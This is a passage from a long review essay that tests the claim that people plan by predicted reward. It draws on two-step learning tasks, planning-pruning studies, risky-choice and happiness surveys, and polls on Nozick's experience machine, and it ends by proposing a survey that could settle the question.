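Daw and colleagues had 17 people play 201 turns each. On average, players repeated a first choice more often after a win, as a model-free player would. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the screen had been the likely one, as it would for a planner. The first pattern appeared in 14 of the 17 people and the second in 10, and 7 people showed both. The researchers then fitted a mixture to each person's choices:

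$$Q=w\,Q_{\text{MB}}+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{MF}}$ is the value that a model-free learner would have stored, and $w$ is the weight on planning. The median player put 39% of the weight on planning and 61% on the stored value.

The researchers scanned the players' brains during the game and looked at the ventral striatum, a deep region that many neuroscientists associate with dopamine. Activity there tracks the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. The signal reflected both model-free and model-based expectations, although on the standard view it should have reflected only model-free ones. The model-based contribution was larger in people whose choices showed more planning. This fits the continuum between habit and prediction that Herd and colleagues proposed better than it fits a brain with two separate systems, but the sample was small and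 the scanner measured blood flow, not dopamine.

The 39% depends on the model that the researchers fit, and it is not the share of decisions that people plan. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes two challenges. Some researchers argue that sophisticated model-free learning could produce the pattern that looks like planning. Others argue that choices that look habitual could come from people who plan with a mistaken idea of how the game works. People also seem to do some of their planning when a reward arrives or while they rest between turns, rather than at the moment of choice. The experiment is still good evidence that people's choices take account of where their actions lead.

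### When planning earns more

Planning in the two-step task takes more work than relying on habit but hardly earns more reward. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players whose reliance on planning rather than habit ranged from 0% to 100%. The difference had almost no effect on reward across a wide range of learning speeds and degrees of randomness.

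There is so little to gain because the right first choice raises the chance of reaching the better screen only from 30% to 70%, and the better screen is usually not much better. In the original game, each symbol's chance of winning stays between 25% and 75%. If these chances are spread evenly over that range, the best symbol on one screen beats the best symbol on the other by about 13 percentage points on average. A player who always knew which screen was better, and always chose the best symbol there, would win only about five more times in 201 turns than one who tossed a coin for the first choice. Planning gains real players even less, because they have to estimate the chances from their wins and losses, and because a model-free player also learns something about which first choice is better.

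Kool and colleagues traced the problem to five features of the game and changed all of them.

| Feature | Original game | Redesigned game |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of payoffs | Chances of winning between 25% and 75% | The whole scale, from −4 to +5 points |
| Speed of change | Slow | Faster |
| Effect of the first choice | Leads to the likelier screen 70% of the time | Always leads to the chosen planet |
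| Options at the second stage | Two | One |
| What one result reveals | A win or no win | The exact current payoff |

In simulations, none of the changes did much alone, but together they made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong.

Researchers also have to detect planning differently in the redesigned game, because the first choice no longer has unlikely results. Each turn starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. A planner who has just found a good payoff on the red planet will head there whichever pair appears next. A model-free player stores a separate value for each ship, so a good result with one pair doesn't affect their choice between the ships in the other.

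The researchers recruited 406 people online, assigned about half to each game, and analysed data from 381 of them. In the original game, the correlation between a player's weight on planning and the reward earned was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Going from no weight on planning to pure planning raised the estimated reward by 0.002 from a base of 0.52. In the redesigned game, the correlation was 0.55. A player with no weight on planning would earn an estimated 0.58 points per turn, and a pure planner would earn 1.25, about 2.15 times as much.

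So better planning increases reward, the first sense of "more strictly", only in some environments. This matches the theoretical point that accuracy increases reward only when it leads to a better choice. The correlation of 0.55 may overstate the benefit of planning, because an attentive player will both learn where the ships go and keep better track of the payoffs. But reward also rose in the simulations, which changed only the weight on planning.

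People also planned more in the game that rewarded it, with a median planning weight of 48% against 27%. They may have noticed that planning was worth the effort. Kool and colleagues caution that something simpler might have prompted the extra planning, such as the fixed routes or the threat of negative points.

### Points are both the task and the reward

None of these games can test the third sense of "more strictly", because the player is both asked to collect points and paid for them, and the games have no equivalent of the open panel.

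Fitting models to people's choices also doesn't test Herd's premise that people score plans by predicted reward, because most of this research assumes it. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning as simulating possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value, and in a laboratory game the experimenter decides what has value. A good fit isn't evidence for the premise, since the same equations would describe the choices of a player who scored plans by how well she was doing at the game.

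A newer foraging experiment happened to include some behaviour that comes closer to the third sense. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026) gave people 30 minutes to collect coins from treasure chests on three islands. Each harvest took three seconds and yielded about 12% less than the one before. Travelling to another island, where a full chest was waiting, took ten seconds.

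Under the marginal value theorem, a classic rule from ecology, a forager should leave when the next harvest would fall below the average rate of reward. If every chest started at 20 coins, a player following this rule would leave after five or six harvests. Following it doesn't require predicting what comes next. In this game, however, each island's starting amount drifted independently between 5 and 25 coins, and players chose between boats that each reached a particular island 80% of the time. A player who knew that a rich island was within reach had a reason to leave early.

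Players left earlier when the other islands were rich and later when they were poor, and this effect was stronger in players whose choice of boats showed more planning. In simulations, considering the other islands earned more coins, though how many more depended on how random the player's choices were. This again supports the first sense, in a setting closer to everyday decisions about when to give up on one thing for another.

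Zalabak and colleagues recruited 150 people and excluded 23, including ten who admitted writing down the boat routes they were supposed to memorise. Writing down the routes was a small case of trying to score well in a way the designer did not intend. Excluding these people makes sense in a study of planning, but a study of the third sense would need to keep them and find out why they did it. Some may have wanted the bonus, which averaged \$1.38, while others may have wanted to play well or found the memorising tedious.

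### Stopping at a loss

Eight moves with two options each make 256 possible sequences, so anyone who plans far ahead has to leave most sequences unexamined. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied which ones people leave out. Their result is the closest laboratory parallel to Herd's explanation of why people refuse the experience machine.

The 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move gained or lost a fixed sum. Volunteers first practised until they could reach a target box in nine attempts out of ten. They then started from random boxes and made between two and eight moves, trying to earn as much as possible. Ordinary moves gained or lost 20 pence, and some gained 140. A few moves carried a large loss of 70 pence for 15 volunteers, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15.

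A large loss often stood in front of a large gain. For example, a branch that begins with a loss of 70 and continues with a gain of 140 is worth 70 in total, but someone who stops thinking at the loss will value it at −70. Huys and colleagues call this pruning. In their model, the value of moving from one box to the next is

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+(1-p)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate gain or loss, $s'$ is the next box, and $p$ is the probability that the person stops thinking at that point. The model has one value of $p$ for large losses and another for all other moves. A person with a $p$ of 0.5 after large losses will value the branch at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0. With any higher $p$, a profitable branch looks like a losing one.

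People were more likely to stop looking ahead, or "prune", after a large loss than after other moves. This was true of 14 of the 15 people in the 70-pence group, 12 of 16 in the 100-pence group and 14 of 15 in the 140-pence group. Pruning was harmless when the loss was 140 pence, because an equally good route always avoided it. It cost people money when the loss was smaller, most of all in the 70-pence group. Yet Huys and colleagues found no sign that people in that group pruned less. They conclude that pruning is a reflex that a large loss sets off, whether or not pruning is useful.

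The evidence of pruning remained after allowing for people's dislike of losing. Someone who ignores a gain of 140 behind a loss of 100 values the branch at −100. To reach the same value after adding up the whole branch, a person would have to weigh the loss 2.4 times as heavily as the gain, and the volunteers weighed losses only about 1.4 times as heavily. The full model, which also included the attraction of familiar boxes, matched 91% of the choices, compared with 77% for a model in which people always looked to the end of the sequence.

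Despite this reflex, people often accepted a large loss at the start of a short sequence, when the gain came only a move or two later. They missed the same opportunity more often when it came later in a long sequence.

Someone considering the experience machine may picture saying goodbye to her family and look no further. If so, Herd is right that she has not added everything up, and she would make a better estimate if she kept going past the loss. But the volunteers' losses and gains were both in pence, so anyone could check that the branch they refused was worth taking, whereas there is no such check for the machine. The experiment shows that an early loss can cut a calculation short, but it doesn't show that this happens when people refuse to enter the machine.

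A failure to look ahead can't explain another of the volunteers' mistakes. From one box, a move that lost 20 pence usually led to the big prize on the following move. When people had at least two moves left, they correctly made this move about 90% of the time. When they had only one move left, they could not reach the prize and the other button would have won 20 pence, but they still took the loss about 40% of the time. This problem was only one step long, and the screen displayed how many moves each sequence required.

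Huys and colleagues attribute the mistake to the attraction of a place that had often led to reward. This resembles Byrnes's value planner, which scores predicted futures by what it has learned from experience to like. Better forecasting would not correct the mistake, since the outcome was already trivial to forecast, though Herd could call it another approximation error.

### Planning with a simpler map

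People also save effort by leaving things out of their mental model of the world. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After every maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

The researchers compared the ratings with a theory of which obstacles are worth thinking about. If $c$ is a simplified map that includes only some of the obstacles, its worth is

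$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-C(c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the route that looks best on the simplified map, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that route works in the real maze, and $C(c)$ is the number of obstacles on the map. If each extra step lowers $U$ by one, an obstacle is worth including when leaving it out would lead to a five-step detour, but not when it is in a far corner and leaving it out doesn't change the route.

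People reported being more aware of the obstacles that the theory includes, even when the researchers asked them before they had moved. In a later experiment, 78 people had to recall where the obstacles had been. Some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered a lot for choosing it, and the theory explained people's memories better than any of ten alternatives. Memory is an indirect measure of what someone was thinking about, but the agreement between ratings, recall and confidence is reassuring.

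These results complicate the second sense of "more strictly". A person with a less detailed map will predict the maze as a whole less accurately, but lose nothing by it. In the theory of Ho and colleagues, the full and simplified maps also have the same utility function. Someone who became able to hold every obstacle in mind might find a better route, but would still be heading for the same goal.

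People also limit how far ahead they plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a game in which disks of different sizes scroll down a touchscreen and the player traces the path with the largest disks. Players planned several steps ahead. When they had to reduce their planning effort, they preferred to look fewer steps ahead or revise their plans less often rather than calculate less precisely. Looking less far ahead could be sensible, since a planner with an imperfect model can earn more reward that way.

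### Imagining a path makes it more attractive

Herd's account depends on what people imagine before a decision, so the most relevant experiments are those in which people imagine something and then choose. *Imaginative Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a series of them. After people imagined taking a path through a decision problem, they tended to pursue it, even when a different path was better. This bias was related to how optimistic they were about the reward along the imagined path. Telling people how they had done greatly weakened the bias.

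A learning model reproduced the effect by adding a bonus to every imagined reward. Suppose one path is worth 12 points and another is worth 10. If someone imagines only the second path, a bonus of 3 makes it seem worth 13, so she chooses it. She can discover the mistake by taking the path and getting 10 points, but not by imagining it again, because the bonus is added each time.

The imagination effect makes people favour whatever they imagine, so a woman who pictured her years inside the experience machine might come to want them more than an accurate estimate would justify. Estimating more accurately would then make her less inclined to enter, just as it would make the man who pictures tonight's high less inclined to take the drug.

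The experiments also weaken one of Byrnes's arguments. He holds that thinking about cocaine doesn't change its appeal because only rewards a person has received can change the value function. In people, imagined rewards seem to change it somewhat too. Kuperwajs and colleagues also mention proposals in which the habitual system learns from the planner's calculations as well as from experience. If it does, predicted rewards could change what a person wants, as Herd's argument requires. But the rewards in these experiments were probably of a familiar kind, and an imagined payoff in a game is much easier to value than a drug that someone has never taken.

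The number of outcomes a person could imagine before an important decision depends on how long each one takes to imagine. Lieder and colleagues called for this time to be measured, and recordings of brain activity now give a rough idea of it. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the brain can run through a sequence of states at intervals of 40 to 200 milliseconds. A slower process, which probably corresponds better to the conscious experience of planning, takes about 800 milliseconds per state.

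At the slower speed, a person could imagine 20 states in 16 seconds, or about 4,500 in an hour. Picturing a year of one's life must take longer than picturing the next step in a laboratory game, but someone who thinks about the experience machine for an hour still has time to imagine far more than a few outcomes. If she bases her decision on only two or three vivid images, lack of time is a poor explanation. Perhaps the same images keep returning, or she stops at the first terrible one, or she has already considered what matters to her.

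### Rare outcomes and extreme outcomes

Experiments with simple gambles show which past outcomes most influence people's choices. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) had people choose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave either 40 points or nothing with equal probability. Two other doors took points away, one always 20 and the other either 40 or nothing with equal probability. People learned what each door did only by opening it. On other turns, they chose between written descriptions of the same gambles.

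With the written descriptions, people mostly took the sure gain but gambled to avoid the sure loss, which is the usual finding in research on risk. With the doors, they did the reverse, gambling more for gains and playing safe with losses. The first experiment's analysis included 56 people. In the second, 27 people learned about the doors first and then chose without seeing any results, which ruled out the excitement of immediate wins and losses as the cause. The reversal for the doors appeared again, but the usual pattern for the descriptions was too weak to be statistically reliable.

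Ludvig and Spetch suggested that people value outcomes on a different scale when they learn from experience. Later research favours the explanation that people recall the best and worst outcomes of a game too often. Suppose an outcome of 40 points occurs 50% of the time but comes to mind 60% of the time. The risky gain then seems to be worth 24 points, which beats a sure gain of 20, while the risky loss seems like a loss of 24, which is worse than a sure loss of 20. Utility-weighted sampling makes the same prediction.

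These outcomes were extreme but common. Rare outcomes tend to have the opposite effect when people learn from experience, because someone who recalls only a few results will probably miss them. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the two tendencies conflict. They analysed data from 241 people, who each chose 288 times between a sure door and a risky door with the same average outcome. For one group, the rare outcome was also extreme, a 10% chance of winning or losing 40 points. For the other group, the rare outcome was zero.

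In a simple model used for comparison, a player recalls three past results from the risky door at random and compares their average with the sure payment. The chance that all three are the common result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

| Risky door | Sure door | Chose risky: three random memories | Chose risky: actual players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +36 | 73% | 91.3% |
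| 90% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −36 | 27% | 6.7% |
| 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +4 | 27% | 24.4% |
| 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −4 | 73% | 79.1% |

Rarity had the larger effect. People usually acted as though the one-in-ten outcome would not happen, even when it was the worst result in the game. But they neglected it less when it was extreme. Compared with the matching choices in the other group, they were 12 percentage points less willing to risk a rare loss of 40 and nearly 18 points more willing to gamble on a rare gain of 40. Mason and colleagues reproduced this pattern by making extreme outcomes slightly more likely to enter the sample of three. Players saw what was behind both doors after every choice, so too little exploration does not explain why they neglected rare outcomes.

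This result partly supports Herd's account. Extreme outcomes do get extra weight, as his account requires, but in this experiment the extra weight was too small to make up for their rarity. People who had learned from experience took risks that, on his account, a few vivid images should have scared them away from. This may be partly because a loss of 40 points is not a catastrophe.

People know Nozick's machine only from a description, and they tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when a gamble is described to them. This is closer to what Herd suggests. But entering the machine is certain to separate people from their families, so neither described nor experienced gambles are a good model of the choice.

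The doors in each pair gave the same number of points on average, so the players' preferences did not lower their expected score. The experiments are therefore evidence about the second sense, how people weigh outcomes when they estimate, but they provide little evidence about how much reward people lose through these errors.

### Looking too often at the rarest outcomes

In most studies of sampling, researchers observe only the choice and have to guess what went through the person's mind. Cao and Scheibehenne (2025) observed the sampling directly in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*. In an online shopping task, they showed people a chart of the percentage of customer reviews in each category from one to five stars. Clicking on a category revealed the score of one review. After 10 or 20 clicks, people estimated the product's average score, and they could earn up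 to £8 for accuracy. The analysis covered 145 of the 180 people recruited.

When nearly all the ratings were good, one-star reviews made up only about 1% of the total but received 11% of the clicks. When nearly all were bad, five-star reviews received 12% of the clicks. A plain average of the reviews seen would therefore be wrong. With the mostly good ratings, it would be about 69 if the product's true average was 75 and the other clicks were in proportion to the chart.

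Some of this clicking was reasonable. The chart didn't show which scores each category contained, so people had to click on a category at least once to find out, and one click is 10% of an allowance of ten. Over-sampling also does no harm if people correct for it, and the percentages they needed for the correction were on the screen.

People made some correction, but not enough. When ratings were mostly good, their estimates were about 7% closer to the truth than the average of the reviews they had seen. When ratings were mostly bad, their estimates were 2% to 3% closer. They still missed the true average by about 9%. This puts them between the plain averager and the ideal reweighter from the invented offer of 1,000 good days.

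Cao and Scheibehenne predicted that people with more samples would get closer to the truth, because they would have more experience of the skewed ratings. But doubling the number of clicks from 10 to 20 left the correction at 7% when most ratings were good, and raised it only from 2% to 3% when most were bad. Examining twice as many outcomes did not make people noticeably better at allowing for which ones they had chosen to examine. Imagining a future is different from clicking on reviews, but it would probably make the correction harder, because people would have no chart of how common each outcome really is.

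## Surveys and individual differences: do abler people choose more reward?

If Herd is right, people who do well on tests of reasoning should choose differently from everyone else. Nobody can directly measure how much reward a person collects in a lifetime, so researchers use proxies. Money is the easiest to count. Expected happiness is closer to what Herd means, but researchers know it only from what people report. The experience machine, Herd's starting example, offers a great deal of happiness but requires giving up nearly everything else.

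### Ability and gambles for money

Someone who prefers \$100 for sure to a 75% chance of \$200 gives up \$50 on average. Economists call a person risk averse if they prefer a safer option to a riskier one with an equal or higher expected value. When the sums are small, risk aversion loses money on average and protects the person from very little, so a stricter optimiser should be less risk averse.

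Lilleholt (2019, *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*) combined the studies that measured both ability and choices between gambles, leaving out those that only asked people how cautious they were. A negative correlation means that abler people were less risk averse.

| Type of gamble | Studies | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 97 | 90,723 | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
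| Gains and losses | 41 | 50,936 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Losses only | 12 | 4,544 | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.04 |

Only the result for gains is distinguishable from zero, and it is very small. If ability and risk aversion follow a normal distribution, the abler of two randomly chosen people will be less risk averse about 52% of the time.

The result for losses also fits poorly with Herd's view, for a different reason. A stricter optimiser should be less likely to take a bad gamble to avoid a sure loss, so abler people should look more risk averse with losses. The estimate is slightly in the opposite direction, although twelve studies are too few to conclude much.

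Even the small correlation for gains may reflect random choices rather than preferences. Suppose a test has ten choices, and the risky option has the higher expected value in eight of them. Someone with no preference who flips a coin each time will take the risky option about five times and look risk averse. If less able people choose at random more often, they will look more cautious on this test. Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, gave a large sample of Danes choice tasks that differed in this bias, and found that risk aversion correlated negatively with ability on some tasks and positively on others.

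Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues conclude from their review that ability is associated with risk taking in various contexts. Lilleholt found that results for gains varied far more between studies than chance would explain, but that no differences in the tests or samples explained the variation.

If the correlation does come from random errors, Herd could still count part of it as support, because abler people would make fewer errors and so get closer to the choice they prefer. But making fewer errors helps people get whatever they want, whether or not that is reward.

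### Abler people consider more, but seldom calculate

A correlation can't show how anyone decided. In *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, Cokely and Kelley (2009) asked 80 psychology students to make 40 hypothetical choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. Right after each choice, the students reported the thoughts they remembered having. They also took tests of working memory, understanding of probability, and ability to resist tempting wrong answers to short mathematical puzzles.

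On average, students chose the option with the higher expected value 72% of the time. Those with high working memory scores did so 79% of the time, and those with low scores 70%. Scores on the other two tests had correlations of 0.27 and 0.28 with how often students chose the higher-value option.

Yet only three students regularly reported working out or estimating an expected value. How often students did so was unrelated to their ability. In a pilot study, most participants couldn't calculate expected values when told to, but many of them often chose as if they had.

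The abler students thought of more considerations when choosing. They noticed that a probability was low, turned a chance of winning into a chance of losing, or asked what a sum would mean to someone with their bank balance. The quarter of students who most often chose the higher expected value mentioned 1.78 such considerations per choice, compared with 0.94 for the quarter who chose it least often. Once Cokely and Kelley controlled for the number of considerations, the ability tests no longer predicted the choices.

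This is some of the better evidence for Herd. He says that people average over too few outcomes, and here the people who considered more of them came closer to the answer a full sum would give. But the task, like the laboratory games, never made the students choose between reward and something they loved. The students also didn't get closer to that answer by adding more accurately, which is how Herd describes the improvement.

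The reports may be incomplete, because people forget thoughts within seconds and may not notice a quick estimate. The students who said more may also have been more interested in the task, and that interest could have improved their choices.

### Choosing against expected happiness

Herd's second premise is that people choose among imagined plans by the reward they predict. If reward means something like happiness, a survey can test this by asking people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose.

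Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, did this with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. In one scenario, people compared a job paying \$80,000 and leaving time for 7.5 hours of sleep with a job paying \$140,000 and leaving time for six hours.

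Across the survey, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. Expected happiness predicted choices far better than anything else the researchers measured. But when people's choices differed from their predictions of what would make them happier, they usually differed in the same direction.

| First option or second option | Who answered | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
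|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Denver patients | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Telephone sample | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Cornell students | 23% | 1% |
| Follow a passion or a practical career | Cornell students | 35% | 3% |
| Selective college or more sociable college | Cornell students | 3% | 22% |
| Visit family or save the airfare | Cornell students | 12% | 5% |
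| Fame after death or an easier life | Cornell students | 17% | 8% |
| Apple or orange | Cornell students | 3% | 2% |

The Cornell percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness. The choice of fruit served as a check on the method, since little besides enjoyment could matter there. The two answers almost always agreed.

An error in forecasting can't easily explain the gaps. A student who overestimates how happy a practical career would make her should both expect to be happier in it and choose it, so her two answers would be wrong in the same way. But 35% of the students expected to be happier following their passion and still chose the practical career. Herd could reply that the two questions bring different outcomes to mind. He could also say that happiness isn't the reward, and that the brain signal he means rises with money and status. He would then need to measure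 that signal separately from the choice, because otherwise the premise would be true whatever people chose.

After Benjamin and colleagues controlled for a person's own expected happiness, other considerations still helped to predict choices. The most important were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. Of these, the family's happiness is the most relevant to the experience machine. But people don't always give up happiness for noble reasons. In the scenario about visiting family, more students gave up happiness to save the airfare than to go home.

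Choices matched expected happiness least often in the scenarios that students saw as typical of the important decisions in their lives. This is a problem for Herd's argument, which is about important decisions.

All the choices were hypothetical. People asked both questions may also try to make their answers agree, so the researchers asked some people only one question, separated the two questions for others, and surveyed 230 students a second time. The general agreement and the systematic gaps both remained.

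None of this evidence compares abler people with less able ones. In the sleep scenario, students at a selective university chose the option they expected to make them less happy more often than the other groups did, the reverse of what Herd would predict. But the students were also much younger, and people answering by telephone may have given matching answers about choice and happiness to save effort.

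UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that, in this group's research, even very informed and very intelligent people didn't always put happiness first. In 2014, the same four economists published *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, which surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The rankings had real consequences, so the students had good reason to think hard about them. Still, the trade-offs implied by the rankings differed substantially from those implied by the students' own forecasts of happiness.

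### Graduates who looked for the best job

Psychologists call people who try to find the best option maximisers, and people who stop at a good enough one satisficers. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed 548 students from eleven colleges and universities through their search for a first job. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about maximising got starting salaries about 20% higher than those who scored low, but were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search.

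The maximisers obtained more reward if we use salary as a proxy for reward, but not if we use how they felt. Iyengar and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the maximisers' fixation on options, including ones they hadn't taken, and partly to their reliance on outside sources of information.

The questionnaire measures a habit of searching, and a person can search exhaustively and badly, so maximisers are not necessarily the abler planners in Herd's argument. Anxious people may also both search longer and enjoy their jobs less. Still, the study does show that trying to get the most of something measurable can go with getting less of what it was supposed to bring. Similarly, in all seven scenarios in the economists' survey that set money against something else, more people chose the money than expected to be happier with it.

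### The experience machine and its surveys

Everyday choices mix happiness with many other things. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick invented a case that separates them. Scientists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, for two years at a time, and once inside you don't know you're in the tank. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

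Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone floating in a tank would not be any sort of person. And the machine would limit them to a reality that people had made. He also told readers not to stay out of the machine for the sake of others, since those others could plug in too. Herd's example, in which a family is left to suffer, therefore differs slightly from Nozick's.

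Philosophers treated the refusal as obvious for decades before anyone ran a survey. The results depend heavily on the question.

| Survey | What people had to decide | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Whether to enter the machine for life | 16% |
| De Brigard | Whether to stay in a machine they had been in all along | 46% |
| De Brigard | The same, with a real life in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
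| De Brigard | The same, with a real life as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to take a pill that gives the pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to take a pill that improves how they function | 89% |
| Bourget and Chalmers | Whether they would enter (philosophers only) | 13% |

De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the question by telling students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, then asking if they wanted to disconnect. Only about two dozen students answered each version, so 46% and 50% are not meaningfully different, but both are far below 87%.

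Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove several biases at once. He described a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half his life in a machine, and asked which life would be best for the stranger from now on, ignoring the effects on his family. Respondents were split roughly evenly.

In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) suspected that the tank and wires put people off, so they used a pill instead.

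Herd expects the more sophisticated hedonists to enter the experience machine, so the views of philosophers, who think about such cases professionally, are relevant. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 13% of the philosophers they surveyed would enter and 77% would not. Löhr (2019), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, found that philosophers answered more consistently than lay people across different versions of the case. So people with more practice at this kind of reasoning don't seem more willing to enter. But many philosophers first met the case as an argument against hedonism, and they may have learned then which answer was expected.

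### Two explanations of refusal

If a woman refuses because her children would miss her, then on Herd's explanation she is forecasting her own future reward and giving her children's grief too much weight.

Her children's grief is an odd thing to include in that forecast. Inside the machine she won't know that they are grieving, and the machine can give her the experience of seeing them happy every day. Apart from the sadness of saying goodbye, their grief won't reduce her reward at all, so an accurate forecast of her own reward would hardly include it. If Herd is right, then, she has put something into the sum that doesn't belong there, as well as giving it too much weight. Picturing more outcomes wouldn't remove it if the grief were in many of them.

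On the other explanation, she has made no mistake, because she wasn't forecasting her reward. She wants her children to be well, correctly predicts that they won't be, and counts that against the plan, even though she would never find out. A state planner would make the same choice, and both Byrnes and Turner expect something similar from people whose desires formed around their families rather than around a reward signal.

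Two theories of reward in the brain make this explanation more precise. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, proposes that people have desired levels for many things, from warmth and food to financial security and moral worth, and act to reduce the largest gaps rather than to maximise a single total. Suppose the woman is 2 points short of the comfort she wants, and her children are doing as well as she wants. The machine would close the gap in comfort but open a gap of 6 points in how well her children are doing. If she judges by the largest gap, the machine makes things worse, however much comfort it offers.

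This works only if the second gap measures how her children really are. If it measures how they seem to her, the machine closes that gap too. Juechems and Summerfield describe the levels as internal states of the person, which doesn't settle which of the two the gap measures.

de Font-Reaulx has a more direct answer. He compares reward signals with the signals from the eye. Light on the retina tells the brain how far away a tree is, but the brain is trying to get the distance right, not to receive a particular pattern of light. In the same way, he argues, a reward signal is evidence about how good something is, and the goodness is what the mind is trying to obtain. Pleasure from a machine is then like an optical illusion, which a person can discount once she knows where it comes from. On this view a better reasoner would refuse more firmly, because she would be better at spotting misleading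 evidence. The theory doesn't need goodness to exist outside the mind, only that people's minds keep an estimate of it and act on it. It is still a proposal, and the surveys weren't built to test it.

### What the surveys favour

In the surveys, 16% were willing to enter and 46% were willing to stay, which suggests that many people favour whatever life they already have. Different samples answered the two questions, so the exact difference is unreliable. A preference for the status quo would also explain why half of De Brigard's students turned down life as a rich artist in Monaco, which someone adding up future pleasure should find hard to resist.

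Herd can use this. For someone already in the simulation, the vivid loss is the simulated life, so salience now favours staying. The same point can also support the rival explanation, though less easily. In this story, a student met the people she loves in the simulation. If she learns that they aren't real, it isn't clear what caring about their welfare should lead her to do.

The prison story is evidence against the cruder view that contact with reality outweighs everything else, since almost nobody chose reality when it meant being in prison. The result is still consistent with a person valuing her family's welfare as well as her own comfort, because the story gives her no family on the outside to go back to.

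Disbelief also makes refusals hard to interpret. Some of the people who refused in Weijers's survey worried about things the story ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. Suppose a man values his present life at 50, life in a working machine at 100 and being trapped in a broken one at −1,000. He does best to refuse if he thinks the chance of a breakdown is above about 4.5%. His refusal is then no evidence that he miscalculated or that he cares about anything besides his own reward.

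The pill raised acceptance from 29% to 53%. A pill is less frightening to imagine than a tank, which fits Herd's emphasis on vivid images. It also lets a parent stay home and look after her children, so someone who cares about their welfare would mind it less. The popularity of the pill that improves functioning fits this second explanation a little better, because that pill helps people do things in the world, but an ordinary hedonist might expect to enjoy that too.

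On balance, the surveys show that a good part of the refusal to use the machine comes from habit, fear and distrust of the technology. This makes the refusal weaker evidence that people care about more than experience. But it gives Herd little support, because removing those distractions left opinion about evenly split rather than strongly in favour of the machine. The survey of ordinary choices is better evidence against him, because people said one option would make them happier and then chose the other.

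### A test that would separate them

In the existing surveys, how a person would feel and what would happen to her family change together. A better survey would vary each separately.

Researchers could describe to every participant the same imaginary machine, which erases the woman's memory of her decision as soon as she enters. Her family would do well without her in half the versions and suffer for years in the other half. Some participants would read one plain sentence about the family, and others a detailed page with photographs. The woman's experiences inside the machine are the same in every version, so a strict forecast of her own reward would also be the same, except for the minutes before she enters.

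Everyone would then say which option would bring them more good feelings over the rest of their life, and which they would choose. Next they would spend half an hour going over a balanced list of everything they would feel in each life, and answer both questions again.

| What the researchers look at | If refusal is a miscalculation | If people value the family's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A more vivid description of the suffering | Many more refuse | Little change |
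| A family that does well, in the flat version | Little change after the list | Many more accept |
| Half an hour with the list of feelings | Many more accept | Little change |
| People who agree that the machine would feel better | Nearly all accept after the list | Many still refuse |

The last row matters most. A woman who says that the machine would give her far more good feelings, but refuses because her children would suffer, has taken those feelings into account. Herd's explanation would fail for this case if most refusals were like hers, but he would have the evidence he now lacks if most people changed their minds after reading the list.

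A few precautions would deal with the known problems. The researchers should ask participants how likely they think it is that the machine works, and analyse the doubters separately. They should start half the participants inside the machine and show each person the versions in random order, because an answer to one version can influence the next. They should also test reasoning, since Herd predicts that abler people will be less affected by the photographs and more willing to enter once they have studied the list.

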